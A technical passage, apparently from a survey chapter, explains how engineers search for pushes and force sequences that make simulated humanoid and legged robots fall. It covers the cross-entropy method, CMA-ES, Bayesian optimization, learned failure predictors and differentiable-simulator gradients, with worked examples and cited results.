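The example also shows the method's main weakness. Based on three trials, the search has cut its spread of directions to a quarter of its earlier value. The push at −90°, which ranked fourth, is now more than 11 standard deviations from the mean, so the search will practically never sample that side again. Keeping four elites would not have solved this, because the mean would have moved to 37.5° and a single Gaussian would have peaked between the two promising sides.

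Hansen attributes the rapid shrinking to measuring the elites' spread around their own mean, as the calculation above does. This always gives a smaller value than measuring it around the old mean. The three elites lie 85°, 60° and 95° from the old mean of 0°, which gives a standard deviation of 81°, larger than the original 60°. Widening the distribution makes sense when the best pushes all lie on the same side of the old mean, because better ones may lie further out. The usual refit narrows it instead, so the search can stall before it finds a fall. Hansen warns of this especially for small sets of elites; with large batches and a wide starting distribution, the difference can become negligible.

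CMA-ES updates the covariance around the old mean. Stulp and Sigaud show that the cross-entropy method is a special case of CMA-ES, with equal weights for the elites, a constant step size and no memory of earlier batches. But their version of the cross-entropy method also uses the old mean, so their result doesn't cover the version that Hansen criticizes, which uses the new one. Anyone comparing results from the two methods needs to check which mean the software uses.

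### How CMA-ES moves and reshapes its batches

CMA-ES draws each candidate as

$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

Here $m$ is the centre of the search, $\sigma$ is the overall step size, $C$ is a covariance matrix that sets the shape of the candidate distribution, and $\lambda$ is the batch size. The designer first rescales the parameters so that those measured in degrees and those measured in seconds cover similar ranges. Hansen suggests a starting step size of 0.3 times the range.

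After ranking the batch, the algorithm moves the centre to a weighted average of the best $\mu$ candidates, usually half of them:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{i:\lambda}$$

Here $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the candidate with rank $i$. In a batch of eight, the default weights for the four best pushes are about 53%, 29%, 14% and 4%, so the best push counts for more than the next three combined.

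The algorithm then decides whether its steps are too short or too long. For this it keeps an evolution path, a fading sum of the centre's recent moves:

$$p_\sigma^{\text{new}} = a\,p_\sigma + \sqrt{(1 - a^2)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;z, \qquad z = C^{-1/2}\,\frac{m_{\text{new}} - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $z$ is the latest move, the constant $a = 1 - c_\sigma$ sets how quickly old moves fade, and $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_i w_i^2$ is the effective number of elites once their unequal weights count. The factor $C^{-1/2}$ puts moves in all directions on the same scale. If the centre keeps moving toward later pushes, batch after batch, the moves add up to a long path, and fewer, larger steps would have covered the same distance. If the centre jumps back and forth, the moves cancel and the path stays short. The step size therefore grows or shrinks according to how the path's length compares with the length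 expected if the ranking were random:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p_\sigma\|}{\mathbb{E}\|\mathcal{N}(0, I)\|} - 1\right)\right)$$

The damping constant $d_\sigma$, which is close to 1, keeps changes in the step size gradual. Step-size control lets the search widen again after a bad start, which rarely happens with the standard cross-entropy refit.

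The last step reshapes the cloud:

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\top}$$

The term with $c_1$ is the rank-one update. It uses a second evolution path, $p_c$, which resembles the first but omits the rescaling by $C^{-1/2}$. The matrix $p_c p_c^{\top}$ has rank one because all its columns are multiples of the same vector, so adding it stretches the cloud only along the direction in which the centre has been moving. The term with $c_\mu$ is the rank-mu update, which stretches the cloud along the steps that led to the best $\mu$ candidates in the current batch.

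A step and its exact opposite produce the same matrix $y y^{\top}$, so the rank-mu update is the same whether the search moves steadily in one direction or back and forth. The path does reflect this difference, because opposite steps cancel in it. Hansen finds the path most useful with small batches and the rank-mu update most useful with large ones. His current default also gives negative weights to the worse half of the batch, which narrows the cloud along steps that led to harmless pushes.

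For the humanoid, the covariance can capture how the parameters of a push depend on each other. If a later push must come from further left to catch the same foot in the air, the effective pushes lie along a diagonal in the space of timing and direction. The sampling distribution stretches along that diagonal, so the search tries fewer combinations that fail to catch the foot in the air.

### From four numbers to four hundred

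The default batch size is $\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$ for $n$ numbers, where the brackets mean rounding down. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), a current software framework, still uses it. The formula gives 8 trials for the four-number push and 21 for the 400-number force sequence. This small increase understates how much more information the longer sequence requires, because CMA-ES must use the trials to estimate all $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries of the covariance matrix.

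Hansen's default learning rates, $c_1$ and $c_\mu$, therefore shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$. Larger rates would let a few lucky trials flatten the cloud into a sliver. Without the negative weights, new trials account for about 63% of the covariance after $1/(c_1 + c_\mu)$ batches, which gives these approximate costs:

| Description of the push | Numbers | Default batch | Covariance entries | Trials to renew 63% of the covariance |
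|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single push | 4 | 8 | 10 | 70 |
| Smooth curve, ten points on each axis | 20 | 12 | 210 | 1,000 |
| Full force sequence | 400 | 21 | 80,200 | 320,000 |

At 200 steps per trial, the last figure comes to 64 million simulator steps, about 2% of what Yang and colleagues allow for training their controller. A bigger problem is that the default needs about 15,000 batches, run one after another, with 21 robots in a simulator that could run thousands. A batch of 4,096 supports a much larger $c_\mu$ and renews the same share of the covariance in about 80 batches, with roughly the same number of trials. Hansen also recommends larger batches for escaping local optima, so there is little reason to keep the default with a parallel simulator.

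CMA-ES can make progress before it has learned the full covariance. The centre and step size adapt much sooner, and the evolution path can learn a single important direction in a number of trials proportional to $n$. If most of the danger comes from one pattern, such as rocking the robot sideways in time with its steps, CMA-ES may find it early. The smooth curve with 20 numbers is safer when the danger depends on many precise relations between forces. An adversary policy with 30,000 weights is too large for full CMA-ES, since its covariance would have 450 million distinct entries.

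Pushes beyond the disturbance limit and flat scores can both spoil a search of any size. The strongest pushes often lie on the limit, and a Gaussian centred near it will draw many candidates beyond it. Hansen advises against clipping these candidates and then treating them as ordinary draws, because this can upset the step size. It is better to run the clipped push and subtract from its score a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the original and clipped versions. When every push in a batch gets the same score, the ranking is arbitrary, and Hansen takes this as a reason to stop and rethink the score. A score based only on whether the robot falls would cause this problem against a good controller.

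### Estimating how often the robot falls

A search for the worst push can end with a distribution concentrated around one disturbance. The cross-entropy method can also be used to estimate the probability of a fall, and such a narrow distribution can make that estimate badly wrong.

The estimate needs a base density $p_0(x)$, which describes how often each disturbance occurs in the world. The search learns another density, $q(x)$, under which falls are common, and draws $N$ disturbances from it. Each fall then counts according to how much the search over-sampled it:

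$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ causes a fall}\}$$

A push that $q$ produces 50 times as often as $p_0$ does has a weight of 1/50. The ideal $q$ would draw only disturbances that cause falls, in proportion to $p_0$. Every weight would then equal the true probability of a fall, so a single trial would give the exact answer. Constructing that density requires knowing this probability, so the cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds. It treats the worst few percent of each batch as provisional falls, refits $q$ to them using the same weights, and tightens the threshold until it matches the actual criterion for a fall.

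*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a self-driving car on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. It estimated $p_0$ from recordings of real traffic. Each disturbance consisted of about 500 numbers, including starting positions, speeds and 404 weights of the network that drove the other vehicles. The score was the shortest time to collision during the trial. Under the learned distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the self-driving car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as random sampling.

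That gain doesn't count the trials used to learn the distribution. For the faster of the two driving systems, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations before drawing the 100,000 for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, the standard error was 8.9 in a million, compared with 14.1 for 100,000 random trials. Judging by their larger random baseline, 600,000 random trials would have reduced it to about 4.6. The method did better on the second system, which drove from camera images. Learning took only 20,000 simulations, and the standard error with 50,000 more was 18 in a million, compared with 46 for 50,000 random trials. With 70,000 random trials, it would still have been about 39.

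For the camera-based system, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the random-sampling estimate at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 in a million, with a standard error of 31, and the random-sampling estimate was 432 in a million, with a standard error of 90. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. Because the four comparisons share trials, chance could explain the pattern, but so could a learned distribution that misses some dangerous events.

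Suppose, for example, that one push in a thousand topples a humanoid to its left and another one in a thousand topples it to its right, so the true fall probability is 0.2%. The search has settled on pushes to the left, with a mean of 80° and a standard deviation of 15°, as in the worked example. If a fall to the right needs a push within 30° of −90°, it lies more than nine standard deviations away, and 10,000 draws will not include one. The estimate comes out near 0.1%, half the true probability, and its standard error is small because it reflects only the draws that occurred. The formula is still unbiased in theory, because a Gaussian is never exactly zero, and an extremely rare draw with an enormous weight would correct the average.

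*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) found such symmetric failures on a quadruped, in two mirror-image groups that differed in sideways speed and turning rate, though its failures included large tracking errors as well as falls.

One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the disturbances from $p_0$. No weight can then exceed 10, which limits how much a missed fall can distort the estimate. But 10,000 trials would include only 1,000 such draws, with one expected fall to the right among them, so this finds missed falls no faster than random testing. Fitting several Gaussians at once, an approach that Stulp and Sigaud mention from robot motion planning, can keep sampling both sides if the early batches find both. Restarting the search elsewhere or keeping an archive of distinct solutions serves the same purpose.

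Long force sequences add a numerical problem because the weight is a product over all the numbers in the sequence. If $q$ shifts each of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers by half a standard deviation, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{n}$. A typical weight then varies by a factor of about 3 for four numbers and about 22,000 for 400 numbers, where a handful of trials would dominate the estimate. Partly for this reason, O'Kelly and colleagues limited the shift in each of their 404 network weights to 0.01. For legged robots, the lack of data for $p_0$ is a more basic obstacle, so searching for a worst push is more practical for now.

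### Trials on simulated legged robots

*Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) compared a population method with two alternatives on two standard simulated bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid. The disturbance was a motor error that multiplied each joint's torque by $1 + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ stayed constant throughout the trial and its magnitude was capped at a limit of up to 0.5. The search chose 8 values of $\delta_i$ for Ant and 17 for Humanoid to minimize the controller's own reward.

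They used differential evolution, a relative of CMA-ES that keeps a population of candidates instead of a Gaussian. It makes a new candidate by taking the best one so far and adding a multiple of the difference between two random members:

$$v = \delta_{\text{best}} + F\,(\delta_{r_1} - \delta_{r_2})$$

It then mixes some entries of $v$ into an existing candidate and keeps the result if it scores at least as well. The differences between candidates shrink as the population converges, so the steps get smaller without an explicit step size. The two baselines were random search and a method that estimated the slope by changing one joint's error at a time, which needs an extra candidate per joint for every step. Analytic gradients from a differentiable simulator avoid the need for these extra candidates.

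Otomo and colleagues averaged each candidate's results over 100 trials because the starting state varied. With 120 candidates on Ant, one generation took 12,000 trials. All three methods had the same search time, 1,250 minutes on Ant and 2,250 on Humanoid.

On Ant, differential evolution found the strongest attack and converged fastest. This attack strengthened the torques on three legs by 33% to 49% and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the gait and tended to make the robot fall. On Humanoid, differential evolution only matched random search, and no method found an effective attack, even at the limit of 0.5. A flat score could explain the tie, because a population method searches more or less at random when it can't usefully rank its candidates.

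Otomo and colleagues conclude that Humanoid is robust, perhaps because it fell so often in training that it learned to stay up. Their evidence supports only robustness to constant torque errors. In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) used an evolutionary search to change the length and thickness of body parts, and found Humanoid vulnerable to changes in both.

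The comparison is also a poor guide to push testing on a current humanoid. A constant torque error can't be timed to a moment when one foot is in the air, and timing is a large part of what a search for pushes has to find. Otomo and colleagues used the reward as the score, which drops when the robot slows down as well as when it falls, and they give no fall rates. They tested neither CMA-ES nor the cross-entropy method. Their result on Ant does show that a population method can beat random search on a legged body when the scores separate better candidates from worse ones.

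*Not an Accident* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method to test a humanoid's safety filter, the software meant to keep the robot from hitting obstacles. The method searches for intermediate goals that lead the robot into a collision. Both it and random search found at least one collision in each of the 35 vulnerable scenarios.

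## Choosing each trial with a model: Bayesian optimization and learned failure predictors

CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method discard each batch of trials after using it to update their sampling distribution, which wastes data when only a few trials are possible. On a real humanoid, someone has to push the robot, catch it in a harness and set it back on its feet, so an afternoon might allow fifty pushes. CMA-ES would use them up in about six default batches of eight. A slow simulator that models flexible joints or soft ground can limit the number of trials similarly. With so few trials, it makes sense to do more computation between them and use every earlier result to choose the next push.

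Bayesian optimization does this with its surrogate model, which predicts both the score of an untried push and how uncertain that prediction is.

### Predicting the score of an untried push

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of any set of pushes as draws from a joint Gaussian distribution in which similar pushes tend to have similar scores. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between two pushes. Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues (2017), in *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics*, used a common one to model how a robot moves:

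$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the typical distance of a score from the average. The length scale $\ell_i$ is roughly how far parameter $i$ can change before the old score stops helping to predict the new one. Software normally picks these values to make the observed scores as likely as possible.

Let $y$ hold the scores of the trials so far, $K$ the kernel values between every pair of tried pushes, and $k(x)$ the kernel values between a new push $x$ and each tried one. With a prior mean of $m_0$ and a noise variance of $\sigma_n^2$, the predicted score of $x$ has mean and variance

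$$\mu(x) = m_0 + k(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y - m_0\mathbf{1})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k(x)$$

The mean starts from $m_0$ and moves towards the scores of nearby trials. The variance shrinks near tried pushes. An acquisition rule then turns the two into a choice, and one of the simplest is the upper confidence bound:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \in X}\ \big(\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)\big)$$

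A larger $\beta$ favours pushes about which the model is uncertain.

Suppose that the direction, timing and duration of the push on the humanoid are fixed, and the search chooses only its size, between 50 and 250 N. Three invented trials gave peak tilts of 8° at 50 N, 20° at 150 N and 14° at 250 N. The hardest push tips the robot less than the middle one because it triggers a recovery step. Let $m_0$ be the average, 14°, with $s$ = 10°, a length scale of 50 N, no noise and $\beta$ = 2. The correlation between two pushes is then $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ if they are 50 N apart and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ if they are 100 N apart. The formulas give:

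| Push | Predicted tilt | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 14.1° | 5.9° | 25.9° |
| 150 N | 20.0° | 0° | 20.0° |
| 190 N | 18.5° | 5.6° | 29.7° |
| 200 N | 17.6° | 5.9° | 29.4° |
| 250 N | 14.0° | 0° | 14.0° |

The next push is therefore about 190 N. Choosing by predicted tilt alone would give about 160 N, which nearly repeats an earlier trial. If the 190 N push tips the robot by only 15°, the highest bound moves to the untested range between 50 and 150 N.

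An engineer can also build knowledge of walking into the kernel. If a stride takes one second, pushes at 1.2 s and 2.2 s occur with the same foot in the same position, but the kernel above treats them as unrelated when the length scale is short. A periodic kernel for timing lets the model apply what it learns from each trial to every stride.

### Safety written in logic

A fall test with several clauses produces a score with kinks, which a smooth kernel fits badly. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, avoided this by modelling each clause separately. They write safety as a logical formula built from predicates, which are numbers that are positive when a condition holds. "And" becomes the minimum of two predicates, "or" becomes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. For the height and tilt clauses of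 the *ADP* fall test, the safety margin is

$$\varphi(x) = \min\big(c_{\text{height}}(x),\ c_{\text{tilt}}(x)\big)$$

Each predicate has its own Gaussian process, which gives a lower confidence bound $l_i(x) = \mu_i(x) - \beta\sigma_i(x)$. The search runs the trial with the lowest value of $\min(l_{\text{height}}, l_{\text{tilt}})$, which is the push that could plausibly be the most dangerous. Minima and maxima preserve lower bounds, so the combined value lies below the true margin whenever each $l_i$ lies below the true value of its predicate.

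A one-variable example shows the benefit of using separate models. Ghosh and colleagues minimized the larger of $\sin w + 0.65$ and $\cos w + 0.65$, starting from five random points. With separate models for sine and cosine, the search converged to the minimum in about 5 steps in all 15 runs. With a single model of the maximum, it took more than 35 steps and failed to find the minimum in 5 of the runs.

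They then searched for failures in three simulated systems, repeating each experiment ten times:

| System | What the search chose | Trials per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking for an obstacle | 100 false readings of the obstacle's position | 250 | Worst overshoot averaged 1.4 cm, against 0.7 cm for random testing |
| Two-dimensional robot reaching for a target | 6 numbers for the goal and the starting state | 200 | More failures than with a single model; random testing found none in some runs |
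| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 5 numbers, including starting speed and engine power | 200 | Worst margin averaged −0.54, against −0.39 for a single model and −0.04 for random testing |

The hill figures are for a controller trained with PPO. The single model found fewer failures on that controller than random testing did, so using a badly fitting surrogate can be worse than using none.

The method copes with 100 numbers in the braking-car test, but that test is an easy case. The car's controller is linear, so apart from a cap on acceleration, each false reading shifts the stopping point by a nearly fixed amount. The search only has to learn that readings placing the obstacle too far away make the car stop later. With a walking robot, the same push can help or harm depending on which foot is on the ground.

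Ghosh and colleagues also prove that if the lower bound is above zero for every allowed disturbance, the system is safe with a chosen probability. The proof requires each predicate to be as smooth as its kernel implies, with a known limit on its roughness. Nobody has such a limit for a walking robot, and none exists if the score jumps when a foot slips. The method can still find falls on a legged robot, but its safety guarantee doesn't apply.

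### The cost of many trials

Fitting an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 multiplies the work by 1,000, and with 100,000 trials the matrix $K$ has 10 billion entries. This hardly matters for fifty pushes on hardware, but it matters when a simulator can run trials faster than the model can choose them.

One remedy is to model only a small part of the space at a time. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) fits its model inside a trust region, a box centred on the best disturbance so far. The box doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of trials without improvement. When it becomes too small, the algorithm discards it and starts another elsewhere. The algorithm can also use several boxes at once, giving more trials to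 those with more promising predictions.

Their experiments included a simulated task in which a robot pushes objects, described by 14 numbers. In all 50 repetitions, twenty local models fitted to 200 points each predicted new results better than one global model fitted to all 4,000 points. By the cubic rule, the local models also need only 1/400 of the computation to fit. The trust-region search beat CMA-ES on this task and on a 60-number path-planning problem, with budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 trials. These budgets are much closer to the scale of simulated testing than Ghosh's 200 trials.

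Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, limited computation more simply by fitting the model to only the last 100 trials. In runs of about 20,000 trials, chosen 20 at a time, this performed about as well as a much more complicated approximation. In a search for falls, however, the model loses the information from its early trials, so the algorithm may return to pushes it has already tried. Trust regions have a related problem, since the algorithm discards a region's model when it restarts. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) attempts to combine local search with models that share information.

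### Why distance stops being informative

A Gaussian process predicts a trial's outcome from nearby trials, but when each trial is described by hundreds of numbers, no trial is near any other. If each of $n$ numbers ranges from 0 to 1, two random points are typically $\sqrt{n/6}$ apart, which is about 0.8 for pushes described by four numbers and 8.2 for force sequences of 400. Almost all distances between force sequences are within a few per cent of 8.2. With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between two typical points is about 0.26 for pushes and $10^{-58}$ for force sequences. For force sequences, the model therefore predicts the prior mean with full uncertainty almost everywhere, and the acquisition rule has no basis for choosing the next trial.

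In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) proposed correcting this by expecting longer length scales in larger spaces. In BO-Arena's implementation, the expected length scale grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 4 numbers to 400 raises it from 0.5 to 5, which brings the typical correlation back to 0.26. According to *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), if the fitting procedure starts from length scales that are too short, its gradients vanish and it can't lengthen them.

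Doumont and colleagues added trust regions to standard Bayesian optimization with this correction, the longer length scales, and found no improvement. Their six main problems had between 60 and 6,392 numbers to optimize. Two used the simulated Ant and Humanoid bodies, but none involved searching for falls. On a set of artificial test functions, the best algorithm differed from one function to the next, so the ranking may not hold for searches over pushes.

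With long length scales, changing any single input number has little effect on the model's prediction. That is reasonable for a force sequence, because applying 100 N for one 0.02 s step changes the speed of a 33 kg robot by only 6 cm/s. But this assumption makes it hard for the model to represent a fall that depends on a precisely timed reversal of the force.

Describing the push with fewer numbers often works better, as in the four-number push or the smooth curve with ten points per axis, but the choice of description matters. When Ghosh and colleagues compressed the braking car's 100 readings with random projections, the search found fewer failures the more they compressed. Antonova, Rai and Atkeson (2016), in *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion*, used knowledge of walking instead. They measured the distance between controllers by features of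 their gaits, and tuned a simulated walker with 16 parameters in fewer than 100 trials. A search for falls could similarly compare pushes by their total impulse and the phase of the stride in which they land.

### Jumps in the score

CMA-ES can handle jumps in the score because it only ranks the trials, but a surrogate model has to fit the scores themselves. When a slightly harder push makes the robot miss its foothold, a smooth model can fit both results only by shortening its length scale or treating the difference as noise. A shorter length scale makes every other push harder to predict, while noise blurs the boundary that the search needs to find. Eriksson and colleagues found that the global model in the object-pushing task used a high noise level to accommodate outliers. Local models help because the jump affects only the models near it. Capping the score at the fall threshold also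 helps by making the jump smaller.

Another option is to model the boundary itself. A classifier predicts the probability of a fall as $\Phi(g(x))$, where $g$ is a smooth Gaussian process and $\Phi$ maps its value to between 0 and 1. If $g$ is steep enough, the probability can go from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a few newtons. The search then runs most of its trials where the probability is close to one half. The Bayesian safety validation of Moss and colleagues includes such a boundary search. A classifier is useful only after at least one fall has been found, so the search would have to begin with a graded score.

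The two models can also work together. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) studied experiments in which a crash returns no usable score. They treated crashing as a constraint with an unknown threshold and used Bayesian optimization to tune a real jumping quadruped. They aimed to avoid crashes, but a search for falls could use the same split, with one model to predict how far the robot tilts when it stays up and another to predict which disturbances make it fall.

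If only the push size varies, repeatedly halving the range may be enough. If the robot survives 50 N and falls at 250 N, eight trials locate a boundary to within 1 N. The result is the smallest dangerous push only if every harder push also causes a fall. In the worked example, the hardest push was not the most dangerous, so it makes sense to test a few smaller pushes as well.

### Learning from a controller's weaker versions

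When only one trial in 100,000 ends in a fall and each trial records only whether the robot fell, these models have nothing to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues got around this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) by using trials from the controller's own training, when the robot still fell often.

The humanoid, simulated in MuJoCo, had 21 degrees of freedom in its joints and had to stand without falling. The search chose its starting pose from a fixed set of 60 million feasible standing poses and applied no pushes. A trial counted as a fall if the head dropped below 0.7 m. Training took roughly 275,000 trials. Of five trained controllers, the median one fell once in 110,000 trials.

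The failure predictor is a neural network $f(x, \theta)$ that estimates the probability of a fall from the starting pose $x$. The input $\theta$ describes the controller version by its training progress and the amount of random noise in its actions. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the last 200,000 training trials. For a new pose, the network finds the 32 most similar poses in its data and averages their outcomes, weighted by similarity. If none is close, it uses a cautious default.

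The search draws 10,000 starting poses, runs only the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, and repeats until the robot falls. The median number of trials was:

| Search method | Median trials to the first fall | Range over five controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 33 | 19–56 |
| Replaying poses that caused falls in training | 10,000 | 9,000–220,000 |
| Random testing | 110,000 | 60,000–180,000 |

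The search took an average of 6 minutes of computing time, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall gain was about 60-fold. The median number of trials fell to 11 when 100,000 candidate poses were screened per trial, and rose to 173 when only 1,000 were screened.

These gains exclude the 200,000 training trials. A team that trained the controller and kept its records already has those trials, but someone testing another company's finished controller would have none. The comparison also leaves out searches that use a graded score to guide the next trials. Uesato and colleagues ruled out the cross-entropy method because each trial showed only whether the robot fell, but the lowest height its head reached would have been an obvious score to try.

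They also used the predictor to estimate the probability of a fall. The approach is the weighted sampling of the previous section, except that two trials from the same pose can end differently. If $p_0$ is the density of starting poses, the best sampling density is then

$$q(x) \propto p_0(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

When outcomes are deterministic, $f$ is 0 or 1 and this is the ideal density described above. On the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 trials to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

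### Whether weak and strong controllers fail alike

The predictor is useful only if the finished controller falls from the same kinds of pose as its earlier versions. In the ideal case, Uesato and colleagues write the probability of a fall as a product:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g$ measures how dangerous the pose is, and $h$ measures how weak the controller is. Training would then lower the risk of every pose by the same factor, leaving the ranking of poses unchanged. The search uses only this ranking, so it would work even with a poor estimate of $h$.

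The humanoid results fit this picture well enough when the goal is to find one fall, because the top-ranked pose would have done no better than a random one if the old and new failures had been unrelated. The probability estimates are a stricter test because they will be wrong if the predictor overlooks a large group of falls. But an estimate can miss half the falls and still be within a factor of three of the true probability. The advantage over random testing also held for narrower ranges, which is somewhat better evidence.

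For one of the five controllers, however, none of the poses that had caused falls in training did so again when replayed, so training can remove individual failures while similar poses remain dangerous. Robustness also rose and fell during training, and the final version was not the most robust. New weaknesses can therefore appear late in training, when few falls occur to provide a record of them.

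All the weak controllers in this experiment were earlier versions of the one under test, from the same training run. The assumption is riskier when engineers have changed the controller to remove a known weakness. Suppose an early version falls because it never steps sideways, while the finished version does step sideways but falls when the moving foot catches on the other. A predictor trained on the early version would recommend pushes that the finished version can withstand by stepping sideways. Training against an adversary may cause the same problem, since it targets whatever made the controller fall before.

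An engineer can check the assumption by training the predictor on the first half of the records and using it to rank trials from later versions of the controller, with which the robot still falls, say, once in a thousand trials. If the top-ranked trials fall no more often than the rest, the predictor won't help with the finished controller. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at worst doubles the number of trials.

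### Evidence on legged robots

There is little direct evidence that Bayesian optimization finds falls efficiently on legged robots. Researchers have mostly used it to tune these robots' controllers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites work on learning a quadruped's trot and adjusting its rhythm generators, and *Co-Learning Bayesian Optimization* (2025) includes a test that tunes nine parameters of a simulated planar walker for fast, upright walking. These results show that a Gaussian process can model a walking robot's behaviour from few trials. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because a search for falls has to model the region where gaits fail, which a tuning search can avoid.

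Recent attacks on quadrupeds have mostly used trained adversaries instead. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one against the Aliengo and ANYmal robots in 4 s trials. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to choose forces of up to 50 N, applied anywhere on the torso of a simulated Unitree Go2. Without a safety filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials. Bayesian optimization could naturally be tested on a single push of that size, searching over its direction, timing and point of contact. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses a population method to search for difficult terrain.

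Failure predictors fit current practice better than Uesato's standing task suggests. Controllers such as the one in *HANDOFF* already receive random pushes throughout training, so their developers could record each push, the robot's state at that moment and whether the robot fell. A predictor trained on those records could screen millions of candidate pushes before the simulator ran any of them.

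## Following gradients through a differentiable simulator

Population methods and Bayesian optimization use only the score the simulator returns for each push. To produce that score, the simulator computes how each force moves the trunk, how the controller reacts and how hard each foot presses on the floor. A differentiable simulator also computes the derivatives of these steps, and the chain rule combines them into the gradient of the score with respect to every force in the trial.

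Gradient search is most attractive for the 400-number force sequence, which is too large for a standard surrogate model and takes CMA-ES many trials to search. It gets all 400 slopes from one trial and one backward pass through that trial. If the forces acted at ten points on the body instead of one, the same pass would give 4,000 slopes with little extra computation.

### One pass back through the trial

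Let $s_t$ be the robot's state at step $t$, including any memory that the controller keeps. The simulator computes

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t, d_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(s_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the motor command and $d_t$ the disturbance. A small change in the state affects the next state directly through the physics and indirectly through the controller's reaction. The step Jacobian $A_t$ is the matrix that adds up both effects, and $B_t$ gives the effect of the disturbance:

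$$A_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}, \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial d}$$

Changing the force at step $t$ changes the next state by $B_t$ times that amount, and every later step multiplies the change by another Jacobian. The slope of the score is therefore a sum of products:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial d_t} = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_k}\,\big(A_{k-1}A_{k-2}\cdots A_{t+1}\big)\,B_t$$

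For $k = t+1$, the product in brackets is empty and equals the identity matrix. If the score is the peak tilt, only the term for the time of the peak remains.

Multiplying out each product separately would repeat most of the work. The backward pass avoids this by starting at the end of the trial and updating one vector, $\lambda_t$, which is the sensitivity of the score to the state at step $t$:

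$$\lambda_T = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_T}\right)^{\top}, \qquad \lambda_t = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\top} + A_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_{d_t} J = B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}$$

For a 4 s trial, a backward pass of 200 of these updates gives all the slopes. The pass typically takes a few times as much computation as the trial, plus memory to store the trial's states. This is far less computation than estimating the slopes by changing one number at a time, as the baseline of Otomo and colleagues did.

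The search then moves all the forces uphill together and brings the result back within the disturbance limit $D$:

$$d \leftarrow \Pi_D\left(d + \eta\,\frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|}\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_D$ picks the nearest allowed sequence. If the only limit is 100 N on each axis, the projection clips each force component, so one that the update would raise from 96 N to 104 N becomes 100 N. A limit on how fast the force can change links neighbouring time steps, so the projection requires solving a small least-squares problem. The length of the gradient can vary by orders of magnitude between trials, so the update divides by it to control the step size.

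This is projected gradient ascent. It can stop at a disturbance sequence that tips the robot to 25° even if a very different sequence would topple it, so in practice the search has to restart from several random sequences.

### Access to the controller, and a score with a slope

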